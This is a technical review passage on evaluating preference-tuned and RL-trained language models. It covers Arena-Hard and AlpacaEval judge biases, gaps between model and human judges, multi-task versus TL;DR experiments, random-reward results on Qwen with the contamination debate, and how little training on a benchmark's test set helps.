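Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard from 200,000 user prompts from Chatbot Arena. They sorted the prompts by topic and had GPT-4 Turbo count how many of seven qualities each prompt had, such as specificity and a need for expert knowledge. After discarding prompts with fewer than six, they took two from each of 250 topics. A judge model compares a policy's 500 answers with those of an older GPT-4, seeing each pair in both orders. This costs about $20 per policy at 2024 prices.

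Harder prompts help separate models. In a comparison of 20 models, 87.4% of model pairs had 95% confidence intervals that did not overlap on Arena-Hard, compared with 83.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and 22.6% on MT-Bench, an older chat test with fewer prompts. Those models were as different as Llama 2 70B and GPT-4 Turbo. Two policies trained from the same base model with different algorithms would usually be harder to tell apart.

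Arena-Hard's abstract reports a 98.6% correlation with human rankings, but that figure comes from adjusting both the human votes and the judge's decisions for length and formatting. Without the adjustment, the correlation is 93.2%. On the same 20 models, AlpacaEval 2 reached 91.9%, well below the 98% in its own paper, so such correlations depend on which models are compared. They also depend on the judge, since replacing GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus lowered Arena-Hard's correlation to 77.0%.

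Style affects these scores too. Asking Llama 3.1 70B for more detail raised its Arena-Hard score from 44.5 to 53.5. With the adjustment for style, the same request slightly lowered the score, from 41.7 to 39.8. Both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard were validated on models from early 2024, and newer models may expose other faults in the judges.

### What changes when the tasks are mixed

The table sets this arrangement beside TL;DR. The last row recalls the comparison of eight training algorithms by Gorbatovski and colleagues.

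| | TL;DR | Many-task setting |
|---|---|---|
| Average response | 37 tokens | 305 tokens in UltraFeedback |
| Example of training cost | About 320 GPU-days for a 6.7B policy in 2020 | Under 16 GPU-hours for most AlpacaFarm methods, with a 7B policy |
| Source of labels | Paid labellers | Mostly GPT-4 and similar models |
| Judge's agreement with people | 67–70% for GPT-4 in the DPO study, against 65% between two people | 65% in AlpacaFarm with a majority of three people, against 66% for another person |
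| Known biases | Length, one team's standards, mostly relationship posts | Length, formatting, judges' preference for related models |
| Scores of eight tuned algorithms | 87–93%, with no clear groups | 21–28% on AlpacaEval 2 with an 8B model, with pairwise losses ahead |

The training runs show that a broad experiment can require few resources if it is small, though they used different hardware and very different amounts of training. For the same number of samples, answers as long as UltraFeedback's would require generating about eight times as many tokens as TL;DR summaries.

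The biggest loss is that human labels are replaced by model labels to save money. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) cites a cost of $0.67 for a human preference label and reports paying $0.0011 for one from GPT-4o, about 600 times less.

A model judge can also look accurate on average because its errors cancel. Cui and colleagues trained a chat model with PPO on UltraFeedback and compared it with other models on three sets of prompts. Its average win rate across the three sets was 67.3% when judged by GPT-4 and 64.3% when judged by people, but the two judgments were much further apart on the individual sets.

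| Prompts | Win rate, GPT-4 as judge | Win rate, people as judges |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 83.9% | 78.5% |
| Evol-Instruct | 57.1% | 68.1% |
| UltraChat | 61.0% | 46.3% |

With 266 pairs in all, each figure is uncertain by several points, but the 15-point gap on UltraChat is large. People preferred the model's response in fewer than half of the UltraChat comparisons, while GPT-4's judgments clearly favored the model.

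Averages over many skills hide changes in policies, as they do for reward models on RewardBench 2. The same PPO training raised the average on 11 tests of knowledge and reasoning from 63.3% to 64.3%. The score on one factual test rose by 2.7 points, while the score on a test of yes-or-no questions fell by 1.5.

It is also harder to find out why a score changed when the benchmark covers many tasks. If a win rate rises on TL;DR, a researcher can check a few likely explanations, such as longer summaries, better coverage or more copying. A higher AlpacaEval score might come from better code, a different tone or fewer refusals, and each of these would show up on different prompts.

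### Studies that run several tasks side by side

*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses both TL;DR and UltraFeedback to test a method for keeping a policy's outputs varied. A small network learns to predict how the model's internal state will change with each new token. The policy receives a bonus when the prediction is wrong, but only for tokens that were not its most probable choice. Familiar choices stop receiving a bonus as the network learns to predict their effects.

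The researchers sampled ten responses to each prompt and measured the share of distinct word sequences among them. Ordinary RLHF reduced this share by 36% to 67% on TL;DR, depending on the model. On UltraFeedback, the change ranged from an 18% fall to a 9% rise. From TL;DR alone, one would therefore conclude that RLHF always removes much of a model's variety. Length may explain some of the difference between the datasets, because RLHF lengthens summaries and longer texts repeat more phrases. On a measure that adjusts for length, variety fell by 10–20% on TL;DR and 3–14% on UltraFeedback.

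The curiosity bonus increased the share of distinct sequences for all four models on both TL;DR and UltraFeedback. A rival method, which directly rewards differences between responses, increased it for all four on TL;DR but for only one on UltraFeedback, although two of the three failures become increases when the measure is adjusted for length. Using UltraFeedback also allowed the policies to be tested on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 gave those trained with the curiosity bonus slightly higher scores. This test is useful because the main quality scores came from the same reward model the policies were trained against, so they would not reveal overoptimisation.

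Raghavendra and colleagues studied how to divide a labelling budget between example answers for supervised fine-tuning and preference pairs for DPO. They deliberately avoided mixed datasets and trained separately on summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics. They did more than 1,000 training runs, with budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples.

Across tasks, using all the data for supervised fine-tuning worked best when there were fewer than about 1,000 examples. With more examples, a greater share of preference data helped. On summarisation, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for supervised fine-tuning did about as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for it.

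The tasks differed most in how well models did without supervised fine-tuning. With enough preference data, applying DPO directly to the larger base models improved their summaries and instruction following, but it helped only modestly with mathematics. Spending less than 10% of the budget on fine-tuning with example solutions before DPO improved mathematics results by 15–20%. When the researchers read 50 answers, they found that the base model often gave an answer without any working. DPO penalises large departures from the base model, so it was slow to teach step-by-step solutions, while a few examples taught the format quickly. A Reddit summary is much closer to text that a base model already writes, so researchers who studied only TL;DR could have concluded that supervised fine-tuning matters little.

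GPT-4o labeled the mathematics data and people labeled the summaries, so the tasks differed in more than their subject. Training on each task separately still showed the problem with mathematics, which a single average over all four might have hidden.

### Random rewards and one family of models

Researchers have also drawn broad conclusions from narrow tests in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where software, rather than a reward model, checks a mathematical answer or runs a program's tests. These studies often use Qwen models and a few mathematics benchmarks.

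*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. This raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when correct answers were rewarded. Random rewards often failed to help Llama 3 or OLMo 2 models. A new training method tested only on this Qwen model could therefore appear to work even if its reward carried no information.

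Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping in GRPO, which limits updates as PPO does. Random rewards raise each token's probability about as often as they lower it, so without clipping the changes should roughly cancel. With a limit of 20%, updates stop raising the probability of a token that starts at 1% once it reaches 1.2%, but a token that starts at 90% can never reach its limit of 108%. Clipping therefore restricts rare tokens more than common ones and reinforces what the model already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code that it does not run, and random rewards raised the frequency of this behavior from 65% to over 90%.

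*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) disputes this explanation, arguing that the benchmark had leaked into Qwen's training data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On newly generated arithmetic, only accurate rewards led to steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on the contamination argument and studies how training with uninformative rewards activates memorised answers.

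Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, instead emphasise the strength of the starting model. Training with random rewards does less harm to a more accurate model because it writes fewer wrong answers that could be reinforced by accident. They also found gains outside the Qwen family, and calculated that the clipping bias was too small to explain the gains.

Leaked problems cannot explain every case. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems to compare two OLMo 2 checkpoints. One was from the end of pretraining and the other from shortly afterwards, when training had moved to more selective data. Both were trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. Training on answers written by the earlier checkpoint improved the later one by 4.5 points on average and the earlier one by 0.6.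 Training on the later checkpoint's answers improved them by 13.7 and 2.9 points respectively. The quality of the answers therefore cannot explain why the later checkpoint gained more.

The best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, while the average gain in its group was 4.5 points. In another test, random tokens replaced the questions. With the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning still in place, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without that instruction, no run exceeded 23%. Training may therefore have made the model better at using skills it already had.

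*Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the studies differ in their models, prompts and clipping. Memorisation may explain much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500 but not OLMo's gain on new problems. The size of the original gain is also in doubt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu list *Spurious Rewards* among papers whose accuracy scores they found inconsistent with official or standardised results, and a baseline that is too low makes any gain look larger. A random-reward run is a useful control whatever the mechanism, and Shao and colleagues recommend testing new methods on several model families.

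### When training on the test set hardly helps

Even a benchmark with no leaked problems may be a poor measure of generalisation. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained some copies of Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on a benchmark's training set and others on its test set. The copies trained on the test set should normally score much higher on it. The table shows test accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter model.

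| Benchmark | No further training | 10% of training set | Full training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8% | 73.6% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 88.8% | 91.7% | 91.9% |
| DeepScaler | 35.7% | 42.1% | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| HeadQA | 52.2% | 72.9% | 75.2% | 75.6% |

The gap between the last two columns never exceeds half a point. The researchers found similarly small gaps with a Llama model, another training algorithm and other subjects. By contrast, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 42.0% on MATH after supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions from the training set and 64.2% after fine-tuning on those from the test set.

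Chen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks can no longer separate good generalisation from pattern matching. That is possible, but a method that generalised perfectly would also leave no gap. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only answers that the model already produces sometimes, so it may just be bad at memorising a test set. The supervised comparison is also imperfect, because even training on the test set left that model below its starting accuracy of 68.8%. The column for 10% of the training set is more informative. On every benchmark except GSM8K, a tenth of the data produced about 90% or more of the full gain, so most of these problems added little that the model needed to learn.

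Their next experiment gives stronger evidence that the usual scores miss differences between models. The researchers divided MATH problems into five levels of difficulty and trained one model on each. The models' average scores across all five levels were almost the same, but their scores on individual levels differed. The harder the level, the larger the advantage of the model trained on it. Models trained on easy problems struggled with hard ones, but models trained on hard problems did well on both.
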